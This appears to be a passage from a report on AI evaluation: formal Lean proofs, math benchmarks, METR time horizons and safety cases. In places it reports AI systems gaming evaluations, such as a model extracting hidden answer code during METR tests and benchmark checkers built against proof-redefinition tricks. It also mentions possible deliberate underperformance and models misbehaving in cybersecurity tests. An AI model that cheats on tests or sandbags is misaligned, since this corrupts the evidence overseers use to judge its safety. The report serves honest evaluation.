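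The first answer matters most, because a checker cannot supply it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published the formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so they had no reason to make it easier to prove. People therefore had to read only a short, familiar part, and machines checked the 17 million lines.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists checks on all 175,187 files of the proof, with no errors. One independent checker, written in a different programming language, checked the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the conclusion had not been added as an assumption. Although Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had helped write the proof, the result does not depend on Claude's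 judgement, because the checkers are ordinary programs and other people ran them too.

On the day Alpöge published his proof, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general version of the hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil reported that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. So AI systems can also referee human proofs, though their objections still need checking. The result of running a proof checker on a formal proof is much harder to dispute.

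Checking very long proofs takes substantial computing resources. In September, Anthropic generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Why First Proof's best score was "six or seven"

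Most AI-written mathematics is still in ordinary prose, and First Proof shows how hard that is to grade, even for good referees. In its second batch, in June 2026, referees rated each answer as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, and the first two counted as a pass. The best system was ProofCouncil, built at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with other models available for advice. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ProofCouncil solved "six or seven" of the ten problems.

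Howlett's explanation is that some answers fell on the edge of the minor-revisions category. The organisers had tried to make that boundary definite. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees who were in doubt about an error to call the revision minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix it that they would not need to see the correction. But this test depends on the referee's confidence, and two competent referees can reasonably differ.

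Problem 3 was especially hard to mark. It asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted coin flips always holds, and nobody has a complete answer. The contributors' solution covered only values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and the values for which the inequality fails. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for a different set of values, including a family that the referees considered new, but missed the connection to a known conjecture that the contributors thought was the main idea. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the solution passed, though a stricter referee might have called it a partial answer.

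ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because errors in the connection to OpenAI's servers used up its time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it was built on, got an essentially flawless rating on that problem. ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others, so Abouzaid and colleagues found it plausible that it would have done so here too. But the outage cannot be the only source of uncertainty in the scores, because ChatGPT answered every problem and Howlett still gives its score as "four to five".

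The referees' reports also show where AI proofs are hard to check. Answers tended to treat routine steps in detail and rush the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. On Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem equivalent to the one it was supposed to prove, but the cited paper, by the problem's own author, contains no such theorem. The author's colleagues were on the panel, so they were bound to notice. On Problem 5, ChatGPT cited a real result but claimed that the result held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere, a technical term that permits some exceptions. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

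*From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the second batch's scores with the October batch's, because both the problems and the marking rules had changed.

### FrontierMath Erdős

A test that requires formal proofs needs no referees. Epoch AI built one, separate from the FrontierMath tiers with the faulty answer keys. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. Bloom included only conjectures whose solution, if a person had found it, would deserve publication in a high-level journal. A system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, to prove or disprove it in Lean.

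Nobody needs to know the answers in advance, and a solution of any length takes almost no effort to check. The evaluators' work is in preparing and checking the problem statements. Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of them, and AI translated the other 18, each of which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warned that errors might remain because Epoch's staff are not Lean experts.

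The checking program, Comparator, is designed on the assumption that the system may try to cheat. It accepts a proof only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to those in the evaluators' copy. Otherwise, the system could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial. Comparator also rejects extra axioms and reruns the whole proof through the kernel, in case the system switched off that check on its own copy.

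At launch in September, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch also gave Astra more attempts with bigger budgets and different settings, at a total cost of over $220,000. These brought the number of conjectures it had solved at least once to five. One of the five was a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Astra disproved it in two of four attempts, so a single attempt can fail on a problem the model is able to solve.

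The 3% is a lower bound on mathematical ability for another reason. A proof checker's false acceptance rate is close to zero, but a benchmark built on one can have a high false rejection rate, because it fails any system that finds a correct argument but cannot formalise it. An earlier OpenAI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet contain.

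Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it does not measure the performance of any one model. Still, a quarter of the problems, which were chosen for their difficulty, were solved within about two months.

### Verified but not understood

Mathematicians were already uneasy about this kind of proof in 1976, when the four-colour theorem was proved with a computer. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy came far more from a desire to understand why the theorem was true, which people could not learn from a long list of cases, than from doubt that it was true.

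In late 2026 the same complaint applies to far more results. As Torres recounts, Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. One had a readable proof, another a readable but incomplete proof, and the third, the Riemann hypothesis, had only Lean code. Aaronson expected it to take years to extract the ideas from those 17 million lines.

Those ideas are often more valuable than the theorem. Once mathematicians understand a method, they can try it on other problems and see where it stops working. When Bloom studied Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture, he found that he could restate it more naturally in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts have not yet properly digested any of the solutions, and they expect the solutions' effect on mathematics to depend on that work.

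A proof checker cannot show how original a proof is or whether it credits earlier work. Astra disproved another of the conjectures six times, and Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments, though he regards such judgements as subtle and subjective. In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 followed a published paper almost line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it. The referees said this would probably have got a human author rejected at once, but Lean would have accepted the same argument.

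People who only need a theorem to be true lose less when no one understands its proof. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and a formal proof improves both. Other formal proofs can also use a verified theorem whether or not anyone understands it. The explanation may come later, perhaps with AI help, as with Fortnow's version of the Unique Games proof. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI.

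The incentives may work against this. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that researchers have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before explaining it. They then have less reason to write the explanation. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to formalise the subject but fear that haste would cause lasting damage. A flawed definition in a shared library, for instance, affects every later theorem that uses it.

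Lost understanding could also make checking less secure. Mathematicians could confirm that a few lines of formal code state the Riemann hypothesis correctly because they had studied the zeta function for more than 150 years. If AI systems begin to prove theorems about objects they defined themselves, the kernel will check the steps just as well, but nobody may be able to tell whether the statement is the right one.

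## What this does to measured trends in AI progress

People judge how fast AI is improving by plotting test results against model release dates. Flaws in a test can make the plot show a slowdown that never happened or a leap that came only from how the test was scored.

### False plateaus and false jumps

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a test can compare models only while they are neither too weak nor too strong for it. Models improve so quickly that they soon become too strong.

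Suppose each new generation of models triples its odds of answering a typical question correctly. The table shows each generation's scores when the answer key is correct, and when 40% of its answers are wrong and no model ever matches those wrong answers.

| Generation | Odds of a right answer | Score, sound key | Score, 40% of key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15% |
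| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 54% |
| 6 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 58% |
| 7 | 81 to 1 | 99% | 59% |

The models improve equally at every step, but with a correct answer key the score rises by 25 points between generations 2 and 3 and by only about 2 points between generations 6 and 7, so the score understates progress as it saturates.

With the faulty key, the score levels off just below 60%. If the evaluator corrects the key before testing generation 7, the published score jumps from 58% to 99%. Errors in a key therefore understate progress until somebody corrects them, and the correction then overstates it. The FrontierMath corrections carried this risk, which evaluators can avoid by also rescoring the older models on the corrected test. A judge whose false acceptance rate rises over time makes progress look faster than it is.

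### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured how common saturation is across 60 benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it equals 1 when the two scores are equal. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 benchmarks, meaning that the top five models scored within about 0.6 standard errors of one another, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

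The finding that nearly half the benchmarks were saturated depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 2,500 questions counted as if it had 50. If scores on such a test are near 50%, the top five can be spread over 6 points and the test still counts as highly saturated. With all 2,500 questions counted, the same gap would be a clear difference of more than four standard errors. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks ranked in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The study is therefore better evidence about which tests are more saturated than about how many are.

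The best models can also bunch together at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. This may mean that the models are stuck, or that the test rejects correct answers. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but chance could explain the difference. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

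### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI progress on a scale with no fixed top. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. The version it used until November 2026 has 228 tasks.
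2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used experts' estimates for those.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times, usually six or eight.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.

The curve is:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the system should complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 1.2 hours.

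A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

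Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to estimate it are limited in length. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). None took longer than 30 hours.

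Models soon reached the end of that range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that.

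When a model completes nearly every task, an ordinary score levels off, but a time horizon estimate becomes very uncertain because there are too few failures to show where the model's success rate drops. Reporting the estimate as "16 hours or more" conveys this uncertainty, but plotting it at 16 hours understates any further progress.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra thought this guess was much too low because progress had been so fast. Cotra also doubted that METR could build enough long tasks of the same kind to measure models through the end of 2026.

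Cheating made the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as successes overstates what the model can do, while counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

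### The November 2026 update

METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

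A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows roughly tenfold in a year, compared with threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The original trend implied that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If GPT-6 Astra was at 40 hours in September 2026 and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach one working month in spring 2027.

The estimated time horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, a doubling time of four months, which is close to METR's figure. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was 2.4 months, and if it was 66 hours, the horizon fell. The rate therefore can't be estimated well from any two recent models and has to be estimated from many models over a longer period.

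### What guessed human times do to the trend

METR estimates human completion times mainly for its longest tasks, because few of them have measured times and collecting more is expensive. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every time horizon is wrong by that factor too. On the usual plot, where each doubling takes up the same height, this shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

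The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Suppose the recorded time is proportional to the true time raised to the power 1.1, so that METR overestimates longer tasks more. A horizon that really doubles every 4.4 months would then appear to double every 4 months. In a January 2026 note, METR acknowledges that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

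ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

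METR also ignores failed human attempts. Counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is probably harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the trend would understate progress.

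### METR's modelling choices

Most of the choices that METR examined in March 2026 would lower the horizons of recent models.

| Change to the method | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in how METR fitted the curve | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that anyone can find online | Usually 5–10% either way, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
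| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | Down by 10–15% for recent models |
| Allowing for random errors in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30% for the best models, possibly 0–60% |

The last row reflects the tendency of the largest estimates in noisy data to be too high. The tasks that METR lists as longest are likely to be those whose lengths it has overestimated most, and these tasks have the greatest effect on the measured horizons of the best models. If the newest horizon were really 30% lower than measured because of this, and the horizon from a year earlier were accurate, measured tenfold growth would really be sevenfold, and the doubling time would be 4.3 months instead of 3.6.

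A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks. METR found that reasonable alternative analyses generally gave results within its wide confidence intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

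In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Moss found that the difference would change forecasts by no more than about a year.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite criticism. Because people also fail long tasks, the paper defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI system is still more reliable than a person. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months while METR's doubled every 6.8 months. It is the task length at which the system's success curve crosses the human one, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the system moves that point a long way. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust therefore applies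 to errors in the human times, but other definitions of the horizon can give very different rates.

### Whether AI ability has a scale

The same increase in time horizon may require more improvement at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data to estimate how difficult each task is for AI systems, and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

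METR's trend therefore overstates progress among models with horizons in the flat region, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the new estimates nearly match METR's. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and the rescaled results followed METR's plot almost exactly. This suggests that METR's line tracks ability well, even where the label in hours is inaccurate.

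They warned that the relationship might not hold for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 300 hours, a small improvement in models will raise horizons sharply, but if it rises steeply, even a large improvement will barely move them. METR's November update extended its tasks into this range, so its newest horizons are the most exposed to the problem.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that measuring how fast AI is progressing requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. No known test provides one. A model with a higher benchmark score is probably more able, but a rise of a few points could reflect a huge improvement or a trivial one, depending on where on the scale it falls.

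Combining benchmarks does not solve this problem. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues introduced to get past saturation, links many tests through the models tested on more than one, much as chess players who compete in two pools link the pools' ratings. This extends the scale but does not establish that ten points at the top represent as much ability as ten points at the bottom.

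One reply to Lewis's objection is that some scales have equal steps in a limited sense. On the scale Nguyen and Fithian used, a given gain in ability multiplies a system's odds of success by the same factor on every task, just as a 400-point Elo lead means the same odds anywhere in the rankings. But those odds apply to a particular set of tasks, and the objection is about ability in general.

Another reply is that many practical questions don't need a scale of ability. Someone who wants to know when AI will complete month-long programming tasks can extrapolate the time horizon, and an hour of human work is a meaningful unit to an employer. Lewis's argument is strongest against claims that AI is getting smarter at a constant or accelerating rate. The time horizon curves upwards when plotted in hours and is roughly straight when plotted on a log scale, and the data don't show which plot represents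 intelligence.

### Benchmark trends and real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of task that their models complete 80% of the time when staff use them. For the same models, the horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's data using the Capabilities Index were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's reconstructed horizon for the best AI on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, while the companies' central estimates work out at about 12 and 9 minutes.

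*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch AI's trial of six models on tasks from its staff's work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks automatically, and evaluators can easily test models on them, so a trend built from these tasks probably overstates progress in work that is harder to check.

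METR has never claimed that its time horizons apply to all work. It reported in its January note that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Its tasks are also self-contained, while much real work depends on knowing a project's history.

Naam discusses three objections from critics: the index may be a poor basis for extrapolation, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and some real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the measured horizon. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks that staff give to AI, a system would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.6, its 80% horizon would be a tenth as long, although its ability would be the same. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no horizon would meet the 80% requirement.

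A 33-fold gap, even if real, would not by itself mean that the trend is wrong. It equals about five doublings, or 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, so if the gap stayed constant, AI at work would be about 18 months behind the extrapolated benchmark. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is only about one doubling at METR's rate, which is too short to establish a different trend.

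In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast of superhuman AI researchers forward to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Naam replies that Anthropic made METR redact its most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

### Tests that still have room

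New models can saturate a test on the day they appear. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, which leave almost no room for later models to show improvement. Tests of longer professional tasks leave more room. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% in November on its test, which covers fields such as chip design, law and biology.

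The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about 21% each, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

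In 13 months, the best agent's odds of success rose from 1:39 to about 7:10. That is a 27-fold increase, equal to three steps in the table of generations above. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the best score will pass 90% in about ten months, and the index will then be close to saturated too.

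## Safety cases that rest on what a system cannot do

Developers also use test results to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written them for decades, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases*. In their scheme, a developer describes the AI system and its surroundings, lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable and divides the whole into parts. It then has to argue that the parts, alone or together, will not cause any of those outcomes. The arguments are of four kinds:

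- **Inability:** the system could not cause the disaster even if nothing stood in its way.
- **Control:** the system might be able to, but the safeguards around it would prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could get past the safeguards, but it will behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety case. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it doesn't matter who uses it or whether its safeguards work.

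Real safety cases combine several kinds of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the company's case about misalignment (models pursuing aims that nobody intended) in eight numbered claims. The first, an inability argument, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is about trustworthiness, and several are about measures that would limit harm. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which is a small step towards deference.

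### The steps of an inability argument

Suppose a company wants to show that its model could not help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The argument might go like this:

1. To make the weapon, this person would have to overcome certain obstacles, such as laboratory procedures that keep failing (the threat model).
2. A model that could get the person past those obstacles would do well on a particular test, such as questions about why a procedure failed (the proxy task).
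3. The evaluators brought out the best the model could do on the test (elicitation).
4. The model scored below a threshold.
5. The score was far enough below the threshold to allow for errors and later improvements (the safety margin).
6. Therefore the model could not give this person the help they need.

For step 1, the evaluator has to know what makes the weapon hard to build, and few people know this. If the danger is that an AI system will act on its own, the evaluator has to work out what would be difficult for a system more capable than she is.

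Step 2 requires that every dangerous model would pass the test, so a low score is evidence of safety. Harmless models may pass too, since a model can know the theory of a procedure and still be little use in a laboratory, so a high score is only weak evidence of danger. When a model passes, the company can no longer use this argument and has to find another. Easy tests give the strongest inability arguments, because a model that fails them is very unlikely to manage the real task, but they are also the first tests that models pass.

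In step 3, the evaluator has to judge whether she has tried as hard as the most determined user will over the months the model is available. The GPT-4 Turbo hacking test showed that better tools can change the result substantially.

In step 4, the grader's most dangerous mistake is to reject right answers, because this makes the model look safer. If a model gives acceptable answers to 60% of the questions and the grader rejects 30% of those answers, the model scores 42%, below a threshold of 50%. Graders are most likely to make this mistake when the answer is better than their own. Errors in the answer key can have the same effect. On the original FrontierMath, even a perfect system might never have reached a threshold of 60%.

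### Why failed tests do not set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper ones. One success proves that some way of using the model gets the result, while a thousand failures show only that those attempts did not find it. In practice, evaluators also often have only days or weeks with a model, while its users have months, and people keep inventing better tools and prompts after the tests are over.

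A model's failure on a test can still be evidence that it lacks an ability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that their test would miss it 30% of the time. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 3%. If the test would miss the ability 90% of the time, the chance drops only to about 9%. The evaluators therefore need to know how often their test misses abilities, but they can measure this only on abilities that somebody has already found.

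The calculation also assumes that the model is trying, but a model might deliberately underperform. Mahran concludes that a safety case built on behaviour alone has to assume the model's cooperation.

### The survey of 16 researchers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities. One of its thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By November 2025, Anthropic described all its AI research tests, including those for this threshold, as close to saturation for Claude Opus 4.5, as the researcher Hjalmar Wijk pointed out in a post quoted in *wunan's shortform*. Wijk suspected that the model was still limited but saw very little evidence in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, to rule out a dramatic acceleration of research.

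In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the maximum scores on the tests. To decide whether the model needed the precautions of the next safety level, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether it could do an entry-level researcher's job, and they said no.

The advantage of such a survey is that the researchers know the whole job, including the parts that nobody has turned into a test. But they were judging their own employer's product, and there were only 16 of them. Even if they were a random sample and all answered no, up to about 17% of their colleagues might have answered yes. A larger sample would narrow that range but would still measure opinion, and colleagues who use a model in the same way may all overlook the same ability.

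METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6 and relied on an internal survey of model use. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR found the threat model incomplete too, since AI could greatly speed up research before it automated the whole job. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Some of this evidence appeared only after the release, so it could not have informed the decision.

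### How system cards word their conclusions now

In 2025, companies began to change their wording and to take precautions unless they could show that a model was incapable. That May, Anthropic applied stricter biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with biological weapons.

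Anthropic distinguishes helping people make known biological weapons (CB-1) from helping them develop new ones (CB-2). In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had the CB-1 capability but not the CB-2 capability, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". It rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remained well below the level of the company's researchers and engineers. But it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

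Other kinds of evidence have replaced the saturated tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview included a staff survey, examples of work in which the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers, the trend in its benchmark scores, and outside testing. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the card, notes that Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about AI research than it had been for any earlier model.

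The examples of poor work are better evidence than failures usually are, because a model must be reliable to replace a researcher, and repeated mistakes that a researcher would not make count against its reliability. Evaluators still have to recognise the mistakes and judge whether better instructions would prevent them.

The trend is weaker evidence because a steady upward trend eventually crosses any fixed threshold, so a model can be exactly on trend and still be above it.

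Evaluators can also compare a model with a stronger one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the AI research threshold because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning is sound as long as the judgement about Mythos 5 is, but Anthropic had to reach that judgement another way.

Staff surveys are also an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that the model helped as much as having everyone work four times as many hours would. In METR's (2026) survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

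Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had probably not doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). It lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

### Hacking tests that models outgrew

Evaluators can often grade hacking tests automatically, since a program can confirm that an attack worked, but models now pass the existing tests. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far surpassed the older benchmarks, which set scripted challenges or asked models to find old bugs. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that its AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that his team had dismissed the tests by late 2025. Armadin sells this kind of testing, so Slater has an interest in the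 claim, but GPT-6 Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench in September is consistent with it.

American agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Secrecy keeps questions out of training data but does not make them harder. By September, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5.1 as matching or exceeding its strongest earlier model at hacking, and the company based its case for general release on safeguards.

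### Wider margins and harder training

One response is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level, as Google does with its early-warning thresholds. Evaluators then have to judge how large the gap should be, which requires a scale on which the size of a gap is meaningful.

Suppose a model with a time horizon of 40 hours would have to reach 160 hours to be dangerous. If horizons double every 3.6 months, its successors will use up this fourfold margin in about seven months, or sooner if users build better tools than the evaluators had. Measurement error can also exceed the margin. For Opus 4.6, the top of METR's confidence interval was more than five times the central estimate, so a fourfold margin would not have covered the uncertainty in the measurement. Evaluators cannot establish any margin with a saturated test.

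Evaluators can also train the model on the task they are worried about, which makes a later failure better evidence of inability. This training requires a reliable signal of success. In hacking, a program can check whether an attack worked. For a weapon, an expert has to judge the model's plan, and training the model to win her approval may make its plans more convincing without making them better. That error is on the side of caution, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

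### Trials with people

An uplift study compares what people can do with a model to what similar people can do without it. It comes closer to the real threat than a set of questions does, and the evaluator doesn't need to foresee how people will use the model. But she has to recruit participants who resemble the people she is worried about, and be able to judge their results.

She also needs many participants. If a quarter of the participants succeed in each of two groups of 16, the model may still have raised the true success rate by about 30 percentage points. Narrowing that to 10 points would take roughly 144 people in each group. Such a study can last months, and the company may release a newer model before it ends.

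Participants may also avoid working without AI, as many software developers now do. METR (2026) has considered shorter, more intensive experiments so that more people follow the rules.

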